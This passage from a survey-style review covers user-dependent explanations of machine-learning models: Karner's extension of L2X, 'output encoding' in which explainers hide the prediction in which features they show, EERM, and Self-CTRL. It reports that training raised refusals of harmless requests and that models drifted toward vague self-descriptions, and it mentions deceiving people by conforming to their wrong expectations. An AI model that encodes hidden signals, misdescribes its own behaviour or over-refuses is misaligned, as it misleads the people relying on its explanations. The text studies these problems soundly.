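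Caraker and colleagues show that when features are correlated, a SHAP-based check for discrimination through a stand-in feature can reach opposite conclusions on different training runs. This weakens the case for using attribution in audits. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* reports that the choice of encoding for a feature such as age can also change its SHAP score.

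Measuring features in bits does not remove the instability. If one training run produces a model that relies on income and the next produces one that relies on the debt ratio, the most informative feature for a user who knows neither will change too.

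## Can an explanation fit both the user and the single prediction?

Jung's algorithm adapts to the user but shows the same features for every applicant, while L2X chooses features afresh for each applicant but ignores the user. Karner combined the two in 2026, in a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. For a case x with prediction ŷ and user summary u, the aim is to show the k features whose values, together with u, make the prediction most likely:

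S*(x) = the set S of k features with the largest log p(ŷ | x_S, u),

where x_S stands for the values of the features in S.

The third loan officer knows only the sum of an applicant's income and time in the job. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), her forecast is too low only because she doesn't know the savings, so the rule shows her the savings. For the unusual applicant whose high income and short time in the job cancel out in that sum, knowing the savings would leave her forecast unchanged. Knowing the income moves it to the model's score, so the rule shows her the income. Jung's algorithm would show her the savings for both applicants.

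Choosing the features to show separately for each case helps, but only to a limited extent. Karner drew thousands of linear models at random and, for a user who knows nothing, compared the best fixed set of features with the best set for each case. When models had 16 features and explanations showed four, choosing for each case gave 0.58 bits more on average. No model of any size gained more than 0.7 bits.

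### Training two networks together

For most models nobody can calculate p(ŷ | x_S, u), so Karner adapts the two neural networks of *Learning to Explain*: an explainer that picks the features and a second network that predicts the model's output from them. For each training case, the program

1. gives x to the explainer, which scores every feature;
2. turns the scores into a mask that keeps about k features and hides the others;
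3. gives the visible features and the user summary u to the second network, which predicts the model's output;
4. compares this with the real output and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

The user summary in step 3 is the only change from L2X. Because the second network already receives u, the explainer can't reduce the error by repeating what u contains, so it learns to show information that u doesn't contain.

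Step 2 needs a workaround because a small change in the scores usually leaves the top k features the same, so the program couldn't calculate in which direction to adjust the explainer. During training, it therefore adds random noise to the scores and, instead of showing or hiding each feature, gives it a weight between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the scores. After training, the program drops the noise and the second network, and shows the k features with the highest scores.

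### When the choice gives away the answer

Training rewards the two networks for accurate predictions, regardless of how information passes between them. Suppose a model multiplies two features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an explanation may show only one of them. Neither value alone helps predict the product, because the hidden feature is just as likely to reverse the sign as not. But the explainer can show feature 1 whenever the product is +1 and feature 2 whenever it is −1, and the second network learns to predict the product perfectly from which feature is shown.

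This explanation is perfect by L2X's measure because it provides the full 1 bit of information in the prediction. But it is an example of output encoding. A person who reads "feature 1 is −1" learns nothing about how the model works, and can learn the prediction only if they know the code.

Such codes can carry a lot of information through the choice of features. There are 12,870 ways to pick 8 features out of 16, so the choice alone can carry up to 13.65 bits. By contrast, the values shown for a linear model provide 4 bits or more only if they account for nearly all the variance.

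*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown L2X doing this with images of handwritten digits. When the explainer could show only one pixel of each image, the second network still identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. The researchers then trained a separate network on randomly chosen pixels, so that it could not learn a code. Given the same single pixels as the second network, it was right only 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the explainer could easily use a different one to signal each digit.

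They also proved that such training can hide a feature that decides which other features matter. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The model relies on a heart scan if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, and on a chest X-ray if the test is normal. The explainer can show only the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the second network can infer the test result from which image it receives. A doctor would then see the image the model used but not learn that the troponin result determined the choice.

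### Separating the values from the choice

Karner splits what an explanation reveals into a part from the values and a part from the choice:

I(x_S, S; ŷ) = F + I(S; ŷ | x_S), where F = the average of log₂ [p(ŷ | x_S) ÷ p(ŷ)].

Karner calls F the feature mutual information. It is calculated using the probabilities that would hold if the program showed the same features in every case. The second term is the information that the choice of S adds once the values are known. In the product example, F is 0 and the choice of S contributes the whole bit.

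One can read F as a forecasting score that measures how much the explanation improves the predictions of someone who doesn't consider why the explainer chose the values it shows. It is therefore a sensible measure for people who don't know how the explainer works. F can be negative, despite its name and contrary to the thesis. For example, suppose a model takes a majority vote of three yes-or-no features, and the explainer always shows the dissenting vote when there is one. Readers who didn't consider why they were shown that vote would predict worse than if they had seen nothing.

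The split reveals an error in L2X's theory. *Learning to Explain* contains a theorem that maximizing the total information is the same as picking, for each case, the features that make the prediction most likely. Karner traces the error to a step in the proof that uses the probability of the values alone instead of the joint probability of the values and the choice. The product example shows that the theorem itself is false. Always showing feature 1 satisfies the case-by-case rule, because every choice leaves the odds at 50–50, but it provides 0 bits in total, while the code provides 1. Karner proves that the theorem becomes correct if F replaces the total information, and that the corrected version also holds when the user already knows u.

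Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) had given a similar definition two years earlier in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They say that an explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the outcome even after one knows their values. Their example is an explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis that shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. An explanation that doesn't encode contains all the informative features used to choose it, so readers can interpret it from the values it shows without considering why those features were selected.

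### The corrected rule still encodes

Karner calls explanations that exactly follow the corrected rule "provably free of output encoding". But Karner also says that encoding occurs whenever I(S; ŷ | x_S) is above zero, and by that test the claim is false.

Suppose a model adds two independent normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the explanation can show only one of them. The corrected rule shows whichever is further from zero, because the hidden feature then changes the sum least. If a user sees that feature 1 is 0.5, she can infer from that value alone that the prediction is probably between −1.5 and 2.5. But if she knows the rule, she can also infer from the choice of feature 1 that feature 2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the prediction must lie between 0 and 1.

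Puli and colleagues had proved the general point for EVAL-X, an evaluation score with the same form as F apart from a constant. The explanation with the best score never encodes if the number of features is unlimited, but it can if the number is limited. In their example, *a*, *b* and *c* are fair coin flips. With 90% probability, the outcome matches *a* if *c* is heads and *b* if *c* is tails. One of the best-scoring single-feature explanations shows *a* when *c* is heads and *b* when *c* is tails, so it never shows *c*. By Karner's formula, the values provide 0.36 bits and the choice of feature another 0.17.

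This is less serious than the code in the product example, because the values shown do support the prediction. But as in the troponin case, the reader can't see why one feature mattered more than the other.

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. This ranking can't be the only criterion, because an explanation that always shows the patient's hair colour never encodes, so it would rank above an informative explanation that encodes slightly.

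### When learned explanations encode

To measure how much encoding results from training, Karner used six linear models with 16 independent normal features, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1 and each squared weight is that feature's share of the output variance. For every explanation size from 1 to 15, the experiment compared explanations from a trained L2X explainer with ones calculated exactly from the corrected rule. Karner then used a new network to predict the model's output from which features were chosen, without their values. Successful predictions would show that the choice of features encoded information about the output.

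The trained explainers encoded heavily when explanations were small. At those sizes the new network predicted the output about as well from the choice alone as from the full explanation, so the values contributed almost nothing. In all six models, this phase lasted as long as

the k largest squared weights add up to less than ½.

In a model with 16 equal weights, seven features account for 7/16 of the variance and eight for exactly half, so heavy encoding ends after seven. In a model where one feature accounts for 40% of the variance and the next for 24%, heavy encoding ends after one. Karner found the pattern in three of the models and then confirmed it in the other three, but has no derivation for it. It is also unclear what would replace the squared weights in a neural network.

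Larger explanations usually still contained some encoding. It disappeared completely when the limit on features matched a natural break in the weights, such as a limit of six in a model with six large weights and ten small ones. Karner suggests that the explainer then has one clearly best set of features and shows it almost every time, which leaves no choices that could encode anything.

The exact explanations passed the test at every size, but they could not have failed it. If every feature changes sign, a linear model's prediction also changes sign, but the exact rule still picks the same features. Each set of features is therefore shown equally often with a prediction and with its opposite, so the best guess from the choice of features alone is always the average. The test cannot detect the code in the example with two normal features because detecting it requires combining the choice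 with the value.

### Two attempted cures

An obvious solution is to prevent the two networks from developing a shared code. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X, which trains the second network only on randomly chosen features. Their independent network correctly identified 86.7% of the digits from the pixels that REAL-X selected, compared with 11.4% for L2X. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, which gave each method the fewest pixels at which it still seemed accurate. For L2X that was one pixel, which cannot identify a digit without a code. Two radiologists provided better evidence when they ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays without knowing the order in which the methods appeared. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

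Karner tried essentially the same fix on the linear models, first training the second network on random selections, then freezing it and training the explainer. This didn't noticeably reduce encoding, and in some cases encoding seemed to increase. Karner gives no firm reason why.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. Jethani and colleagues tested whether the values shown support the prediction, while Karner tested whether the choice of which values to show reveals the prediction by itself. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second. REAL-X often selected pixels all along the digit, so their positions would probably reveal the digit even without their brightness.

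Karner's second fix added a third network, a detector for predicting the output from the choice of features alone. The explainer received a penalty when the detector could tell outputs apart. The choices then revealed less about the output, but training became very unstable and the explanations, which the fix was meant to protect, became less informative.

Karner argues that no practical version of the method can avoid encoding, because the second network always needs to be given which features were selected as well as their values. A 5 for income and a 5 for late payments mean different things. This is a good argument against training the networks together. But a network trained only on random selections can't learn a code from them, and Jethani and colleagues show that, with ideal training, it learns exactly the face-value probabilities that F requires. That would leave only the encoding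 in the corrected rule itself.

### Six simulated users

Karner tested the user-dependent version on two of the linear models. In model A, six features account for almost all the variance, while in model B the weights decline gradually. Each of the six simulated users knows the values of two, four or eight features, selected in one of the six ways described earlier. These range from choosing the features with the largest weights to choosing the most informative set for each case.

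The benchmark is a newcomer who knows no features and receives the best ones, as many as the user ends up with. For example, Karner compares a user who knows four features and receives three more with a newcomer who receives the best seven. The second column of the table covers exact explanations, and the third covers encoding in trained explanations.

| Features the user knows | Does the user catch up with the newcomer? | Encoding in trained explanations |
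|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | Yes, after at most about three more features | Much as without a user |
| Smallest weights | In accuracy, after a few features; in bits, no | Strong, and shifted to other sizes |
| Random | Yes, from a low start | Strong, but weaker when the user knows more |
| Largest values | Yes, from a better start | Clearly weaker |
| Largest value times weight | Yes, quickly | Almost none in model A, strong in model B |
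| Most informative set | Level from the start | Little or none, with one exception |

The user who knows the smallest weights is the hardest case, because those features count toward the total but carry little information. A few well-chosen features make this user's predictions nearly as accurate as the newcomer's. The gap in bits remains because it depends on the ratio between the two users' errors, which can be large even when both errors are tiny.

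Karner extends the half rule to users who always know the same features. Heavy encoding lasts as long as the user's features and the best k others together account for less than half the variance. In model B, encoding should normally end after four features, but it should end after one for a user who knows the eight weakest, because those already account for about a quarter of the variance. Karner found no reliable rule for users whose knowledge varies from case to case. Encoding tended to weaken as they knew more, but the fifth user in the table doesn't fit that trend.

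The benchmark is demanding, and it is encouraging that most users reach it, but it doesn't measure what tailoring adds. To measure that, one would give the same user a tailored and a generic explanation of the same size and compare the gains. The difference would depend heavily on the user. Suppose each explanation shows a fixed pair of features from model B. If the user already knows the two most important features, the generic pair repeats them and adds 0 bits, while the tailored pair shows the next two and adds 0.24 bits. If the user knows the two least important features instead, the generic pair is already the best choice, so tailoring adds nothing.

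### Evidence against the prediction

A rule that picks the features that make the prediction most likely seems likely to produce one-sided explanations. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed that many attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, have this fault because they score features by their support for one particular answer. An explanation that shows only the highest-scoring features leaves out those that count against the answer. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital patient has a 55% chance of readmission, and the notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", the chance may look like 80%.

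Whether Karner's rule does the same depends on what it explains. For example, the second loan officer knows the applicant's income. The model is again 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃, where x₁ is income, x₂ is time in the job and x₃ is savings, and the bank lends to anyone who scores above 0. This applicant has an income of 1, time in the job of −1.5 and savings of 1. The score is 2 − 2.25 + 1 = 0.75, so the bank narrowly approves the loan. The officer expects a score of 2 from the income and can see one more feature.

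| Feature shown | Score she then expects | Likelihood of the actual score, 0.75 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | −0.25 | **0.24** | 40% |
| Savings | 3 | 0.09 | **98%** |

If the rule explains the score, it shows time in the job, the strongest evidence against the applicant, because the rule penalizes errors in both directions and leaving this out would make the score look much too high. If the rule explains the decision, it shows the savings. The officer is then almost sure, correctly, that the applicant was approved, but she thinks the applicant passed easily and doesn't know that the short time in the job nearly led to a refusal.

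Karner's experiments all use numerical predictions, so they couldn't reveal this problem. It would matter in practice because many models output a category, such as "approve" or "high risk", and their users often want to know how close the decision was.

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose comparing explanations across all possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives readmission a 55% probability, while one explanation makes it look 80% likely and another makes it look 50% likely. The first explanation scores better if only the predicted answer counts. Averaged over both answers, the first leaves 1.22 bits of uncertainty and the second leaves 1 bit, so the second scores better. L2X's original objective already averages in this way when a model supplies probabilities. Karner instead treats the prediction as a single fixed output, so anyone applying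 the method to a classifier should use it to explain the probability rather than the category.

### From simulated users to people

Karner tested only linear models with independent features, because their exact explanations can be calculated and compared with the trained ones. But a bank could simply print the formula of a linear model with 16 features. Users need help with neural networks, for which no exact explanations are available for comparison. The thesis does not establish how well the method works on them.

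The users were formulas too, which affects the training as well as the results. The second network needs a user summary for every training case, and Karner's training set has 100,000 cases. A formula can supply that many summaries in seconds, but a loan officer can't mark the important features in 100,000 files. Karner suggests training a single model to imitate many users, so that each new user would need to supply only enough examples to show how they differ from the others.

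## Can a model be trained so that its user can predict it?

Jung's and Karner's methods leave the model unchanged and fit the explanation to the user. Explainable empirical risk minimization (EERM) instead changes the model so that the user can anticipate its predictions without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues first posted this method in 2020, revised it in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024.

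Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the function h with the smallest average error on past cases. EERM adds a penalty for the uncertainty about the prediction that remains once the user signal u is known:

minimize (average error of h) + λ · H(ŷ | u).

The number λ determines how much accuracy the model may give up to become more predictable, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Alternatively, one can set a limit η on the uncertainty:

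minimize (average error of h), subject to H(ŷ | u) ≤ η.

The limit is easier to use for someone with a target in mind, while the penalty is usually easier to compute with.

For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues assume normal distributions, as Jung did, and replace the entropy with the variance of the prediction given u. The program then chooses the weights w and a number α that minimize

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ (ŷ − αu)², where ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

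The first sum pulls the predictions towards the true outcomes, and the second pulls them towards a multiple of the user's signal.

### What predictability costs

Suppose a bank predicts an outcome y from one feature x, both with an average of zero. The feature has a variance of 1, the outcome has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1. If the prediction is ŷ = wx, its average squared error is

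1.25 − 2w + w².

The error is smallest at w = 1, where it is 0.25.

A loan officer has a rough idea of the feature, and its variance given her signal is 0.5. The variance of the prediction given her signal is therefore 0.5w², or 0.5 for the most accurate model. If the bank wants this variance to be at most 0.125, w can be at most 0.5. The squared error then doubles to 0.5. Setting λ = 2 in the penalized version gives the same model.

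The officer's uncertainty has fallen by ½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.125) = 1 bit. But halving the weight has also halved every prediction, so the predictions' total variance has dropped from 1 to 0.25. Before and after the change, her signal accounts for half of the variance and gives her 0.5 bits of information about the prediction. The model is easier to predict only because its predictions are now closer to the average.

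EERM can do more when there are several features. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each has variance 1, and the officer knows x₁. With λ = 1, training keeps the full weight on x₁ and halves the weight on x₂. The squared error rises by 0.25, but x₁ now accounts for 80% of the variance in the predictions instead of 50%. The error would rise less if the two features were nearly interchangeable, because the model could then rely on the one she knows.

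### Shallow trees

Zhang and colleagues also give a version for decision trees that make yes-or-no predictions. When the user signal u is also yes-or-no, the program splits the training cases by its value and trains a separate tree on each group. If the limit is η bits, no path through a tree may contain more than η questions, with η rounded up to a whole number. They reason that each yes-or-no question can add at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the tree's prediction.

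A yes-or-no prediction never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so a limit of 2 bits doesn't restrict the uncertainty and only makes the trees shallower. The tree version also needs the user's signal for every new case, to decide which of the two trees to use, while the linear version needs it only during training.

Shallow trees aren't necessarily predictable either. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, with no description of how it worked, and then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted even algorithms based on large language models well if the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. When an algorithm didn't meet both conditions,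 their guesses were close to chance, even if it only counted certain words. A tree with two splits on unexpected words could therefore be harder to predict than a neural network that detects insults.

### Temperatures and tweets

Zhang and colleagues tested EERM on the Finnish temperatures and the tweets described earlier, using simulated users whose signals they built from the labels. In the temperature experiment, they trained a model to predict a day's high from its low. As they tightened the limit on uncertainty, the model's weight on the low fell and its error rose. The journal version tried several levels of noise in the user's signal, and the same limit reduced accuracy more when the signal was noisier.

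This model has only one feature, so the argument from the loan example applies. Tightening the limit flattened the forecasts towards the average high, but it couldn't make them follow the user's knowledge any more closely.

In the other experiment, which used about 25,000 tweets, the model predicted from the words in a tweet whether most raters had judged it inappropriate. The user's signal was whether the tweet contained any of five words common in inappropriate tweets. With a limit of 2 bits, the trees classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly.

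Zhang and colleagues give no baseline for this figure, such as the accuracy of an unrestricted tree, of the five-word signal alone, or of always giving the more common answer. If 80% of the tweets were inappropriate, for example, a program that called every tweet inappropriate would be right 80% of the time. Without such comparisons, the experiment doesn't show how much the limit reduced accuracy or whether it made the model more predictable.

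### A model that always gives the same answer

If a bank's model refuses every applicant, the bank's officers can predict every decision. Their remaining uncertainty is zero, so the model is perfectly explainable by EERM's measure. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a very large λ reduces accuracy, and leave the choice of λ to whoever trains the model.

In the linear version, the error term prevents this outcome at moderate values of λ, but only because the penalty uses variance instead of entropy. Zhang and colleagues treat replacing entropy with variance as a harmless change in the scale of λ. That is true when the method sets a limit on entropy, but not when it uses a penalty. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so it falls toward negative infinity as the variance approaches zero. If the penalty used entropy, a constant prediction would be the best solution for any λ above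 zero.

The journal version of Zhang and colleagues' paper adds an overall score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and predictability, each measured from 0 to 1. A constant model with the worst possible accuracy scores 0. The score helps when comparing finished models, but training doesn't use it.

One could also treat the signal as a forecast by fixing α at 1 instead of letting the program choose it. The table compares the two measures of predictability when the officer's signal is her best guess at what the original one-feature model will predict.

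| Weight on the feature | Squared error | Variance of the prediction given her signal | Average squared gap between her guess and the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 (constant) | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The constant model is the most predictable by EERM's measure but no better than the original by the gap, because someone who expects predictions to vary will be surprised when they don't. But the officer would soon learn to expect the same answer every time, so the gap describes her first encounters with the constant model better than her later ones. Jung's 2025 textbook compares predictions with users' guesses in a way similar to the gap.

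### When the user is wrong

A model that conforms to a user's mistaken or prejudiced expectations may become more predictable but less accurate. Suppose repayment depends only on income, but an officer judges applicants by their neighbourhood. The model can use both features, each with variance 1, and the officer's signal is the neighbourhood score. The table shows the weights on income and neighbourhood after training with λ = 1.

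| Training method | Neighbourhood unrelated to income | Correlation of 0.6 with income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| EERM | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Signal treated as a forecast (α = 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If neighbourhood is unrelated to income, a model trained with EERM doesn't learn the prejudice, but its predictions still get worse because EERM halves the weight on income. If the two are correlated, EERM moves some of the weight to neighbourhood, so two applicants with the same income get different scores because of where they live. Treating the signal as a forecast stops EERM from rewarding constant predictions, but it makes the model learn the prejudice in both cases.

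In this example, the officer can predict the model more easily, while the applicants are harmed by its errors. The bank could remove neighbourhood from the inputs, but other features might still serve as proxies for it.

Research on robots had already raised the idea of conforming to people's wrong expectations. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), a program learned from people's feedback which plans they would find natural, and used this to guide a simulated car and a delivery robot. People found the resulting plans easier to understand than the optimal ones. The paper suggests several behaviours that future work could explore, including deceiving people by conforming to or reinforcing their wrong expectations.

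### When the user is an expert

Zhang and colleagues reply that a good signal is a form of domain knowledge. Suppose a hospital has 500 measurements on each of only 50 patients. Many measurements will seem to predict the outcome just by chance, and a model could easily learn these patterns. If an experienced doctor has also judged each case, pulling the predictions towards those judgements could make the model more accurate for new patients. The benefit would not appear in the training error, because adding a penalty or limit can never reduce that error.

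Building prior knowledge into a model is a well-established idea. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reviews several ways to do it, including penalties during training. Under the definition used there, prior knowledge must come from a source independent of the data. Some researchers have also designed neural networks whose units represent genes and whose connections represent known influences between them.

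Zhang and colleagues derived the signals in both experiments from the labels, so the experiments can't show whether a real expert's judgements would improve a model. They don't report better accuracy than ordinary training in either experiment.

### Training with real people

Two years before EERM, Lage, Ross and colleagues measured predictability with people in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They trained hundreds of models and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. They showed people a decision tree and a case, and timed how long they took to work out the tree's prediction. After each test, a program used the results so far to choose which model to test next, so ten rounds were enough to search a large collection.

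They ran the full procedure on two tasks, telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and predicting who earned over $50,000. Response times fell in both. The search ended with a tree with few questions and short paths for mushrooms, and one with few features for income. Using a fixed definition of simplicity might therefore have led to the wrong model for one of the tasks.

The accuracy threshold was 95% for mushrooms and 80% for income, which rules out constant predictions because the classes were balanced and a constant answer would have been right only half the time. The threshold also limits how much accuracy the model can lose to suit its users. But the participants were machine-learning researchers, and a pilot with online workers gave results too variable for the method to be affordable. The participants could also see the tree, so their times show how easily they could follow it,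 not whether they could predict its answer beforehand.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied the expectations people form by using a model. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. They could accept a program's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or take no risk and earn nothing. The program was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern players could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

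Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received a new program that was right 85% of the time. They did better than players who kept the old program if the new one made no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, because they had to learn again when to trust it. This is direct evidence that a less accurate model can be more useful if people know what to expect from it.

Bansal and colleagues train the new model with an added penalty for errors on cases that the previous model got right. Without the penalty, a credit-risk model retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200 was more accurate overall, but got about a third of the cases that the old model had got right wrong. The penalty prevented some of these new errors with little loss of accuracy, though preventing most of them reduced accuracy more. The method uses no information from individual users, since it treats the old model's correct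 answers as what users expect.

### Learning explanations from users

In *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018) also ask users for extra information about the training cases, but in the form of explanations. Each training case has features x, a label y and an explanation e that someone in the field would find meaningful. The model learns to produce both y and e for new cases. In the simplest version, each combination of label and explanation becomes a category, such as "refuse, too much debt", and any ordinary classifier can learn to predict the category.

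The explanations use the users' own vocabulary and level of detail, which helps when the features mean nothing to them. EERM, by contrast, changes the predictions and gives the user nothing to read. Codella and colleagues say that their method imitates human reasoning and does not probe the model's. A model could therefore learn that officers usually mention debt in such cases, and give debt as the reason for a refusal based on something else.

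They tested the method on three public datasets and a set of tic-tac-toe positions:

- For photographs, the explanations were ratings of 11 attributes related to aesthetic quality. The best version placed 52.6% of the photographs in the right one of three quality classes, compared with 41.4% for an ordinary network. But the same technique without the explanations reached 51.1%, so they contributed little of the gain.
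- For smells, the explanations were ratings such as "sour" and "burnt", and the model predicted how pleasant a molecule smelled. The best version was right for 65.2% of the molecules and the best one without explanations for 60.9%, a difference of three molecules out of 69.
- For skin images, the explanation was one of 47 groups of similar-looking images. The best version chose the right group about 45% of the time.

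For these explanations, Codella and colleagues mostly used existing ratings and a non-expert's grouping of the skin images, rather than asking users. The experiments show that a model can learn to reproduce such descriptions to some extent, but they don't test whether doctors or other users would find the descriptions meaningful.

### Language models that follow their own rules

The recent work closest to EERM is *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models so that their behavior matches their own descriptions of it. The researchers prompted a small Llama model for a rule describing how it handled a type of request, and separately gave it requests of that type. They then trained the model to fit its replies to the rule, the rule to its replies, or both.

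The constant-prediction problem arises again here, because a model whose stated rule is to refuse everything, and which does so, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues penalized refusals that the stated rule didn't call for and kept training the model to follow ordinary instructions. They also found that models drifted towards rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any reply but don't help anyone predict what the model will do.

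The test of predictability had Google's Gemini guess whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. On the measure that Mayne and colleagues use, where 1 means the explanation removed all the errors, the original rules scored −0.09. Training only the rules raised the score to 0.81. Training only the replies lowered it to −0.29, although this training also reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%.

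In a second test, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under its own rule. The model originally refused 36% of them, but 62% after training on the replies and 92% after training on the rules. Improving the model's explanations therefore helped on both tests, while changing its behaviour helped on this one and hurt on the other. Training on the replies also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

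Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained only the explanation, which was the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to an altered question. In one part of the study, they used only altered questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer. The simulator couldn't succeed on these by answering from its own knowledge, so the reward depended on giving it information it didn't already expect. Its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on these questions, and by 35 points in a narrower test of whether the reasoning revealed the influence of a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion.

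Such gains may not carry over to other recipients. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations on five simulators of different strengths. The explanations improved the weaker simulators' predictions but worsened those of the stronger simulators, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

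## How can a system find out what a person already knows?

Jung's and Karner's methods both need a record of the user's knowledge for many cases, and in nearly all the experiments this record came from a formula. Karner leaves open how to obtain such profiles from human users, and expects human profiles to be less coherent than the simulated ones.

Real users can supply such records for only a small sample of cases, which leaves gaps. If a loan officer judges 200 applications and 5% of them mention a bankruptcy, the system has only ten examples of how she judges applications that mention one. A practical system therefore has to collect something easier to provide than a full set of summaries, or assume part of what the user knows.

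### Four kinds of data about a person

Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, sort the data that a system could use into four kinds.

| Kind of data | What it could be for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | How much she knows about machine learning and about lending |
| Decision information | Which parts of a file she relies on when she judges an applicant herself |
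| Preferences | Whether she likes sentences or charts, and how long she is willing to read |
| Purpose | Whether she wants to check the model, improve it or justify a decision |

Decision information comes closest to the user summary, because it can differ from one applicant to the next. A short questionnaire could cover most of the rest, but it wouldn't give a program the user's expectation for a particular applicant.

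People can easily say whether they are experts and what they want an explanation for, so an interview is enough to learn this. But much of the knowledge they use in a decision is tacit, meaning they find it hard to put into words. To uncover tacit knowledge, Schneider and Handali suggest watching people at their usual work or giving them a modified task. For example, a program can log clicks and cursor movements, or have people sharpen the parts of an image they need to see. In one modified task, the repertory grid, people see three items and describe how two are alike and differ from the third. A loan officer comparing three applications might say that two of the applicants live beyond their means, a category not recorded in the file.

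The effort required of the user ranges from none to a great deal. A shop that explains its recommendations using reviews the customer has already written requires no extra effort. Other systems need repeated feedback on explanations that the user has studied carefully. Users also give up some privacy, a little by revealing a preferred type of chart and much more by revealing a measure of their intelligence. Schneider and Handali cite a survey in which the consumers who most valued openness about data were less willing to share their own.

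They also found that nobody had yet developed a general method that collected user data specifically for explanations and then adapted the explanations automatically. Existing systems that did adapt automatically mostly explained recommendations, where data about the user were already available. Jung and Nardelli's procedure came out a year later, but it left the data collection to others.

Knowing which features a person looks at doesn't settle which ones to show her. Schneider and Handali give the example of a program that identifies a bird mainly by its body, and a user who identifies birds by their heads. A picture highlighting the head would make sense to her, but it would be unfaithful if the program wouldn't have reached the same answer from the head. They suggest using her habits to choose between features that matter equally to the model. Jung and Nardelli's rule would instead treat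 the head as something she has already taken into account and show her the body.

### Letting people set the weights

The cheapest way to learn about users is to give them some settings. Becker, in *Personalized Explanations*, does this for counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. "Smallest" has no objective meaning when one change is in euros and another in months, so the user gives each feature a weight w, and the program measures the size of a change as

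√(Σ wᵢ × (change in feature i)²).

A refused applicant might be able to get the loan by cutting the amount by 2 units or changing its length by 3. With equal weights, the program suggests cutting the amount because that is the smaller change. If she needs the money and gives the amount a weight of 4, cutting it counts as √(4 × 2²) = 4, which is more than 3, so the program suggests changing the length. She can also exclude her place of birth from the suggested changes, or specify that her age can only increase.

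This takes a few minutes and no labelled cases, but it records what she would rather change instead of what she knows. Becker also proposes processing such personal data in a part of the computer's processor that even the operating system can't read, and showing users how a system's behaviour would change if they withheld an item. These design ideas have not been tested on people.

*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) applies weights to vocabulary. The method starts from rules such as "if education is PhD and weekly hours exceed 65, then income is high", and from a network of concepts in which "PhD" falls under "higher education" and long hours fall under "overtime". Each user gives every concept a weight between 0 and 1 for how familiar or important it is. For each condition in a rule, the program picks the concept with the highest weight among the original term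 and the broader ones above it. It then averages the chosen weights:

- A general user gives 0.9 to "higher education" and 0.85 to "overtime", so she sees those words, and the rule's average is 0.875.
- An expert gives 0.7 to "PhD" and 0.9 to "more than 65 hours", so he sees the exact terms, and the average is 0.8.

The program combines this average with a measure of how well the rule fits the data. On five datasets, the resulting explanations matched their intended user better than the originals did, with a slight loss of accuracy. But the researchers scored the match using the same weights the program used to choose the words, so an improvement was almost certain. They also simulated the two users on each dataset, using weights from ChatGPT.

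Broader words can change which people a rule covers. Someone with a bachelor's degree who works 70 hours a week satisfies the general user's version of the rule but not the original. The program tests its new rules on the data, so they can be accurate about incomes and still misdescribe the model they came from. Familiar vocabulary makes an explanation readable, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation contains anything the user didn't know.

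### Estimating expertise from labels

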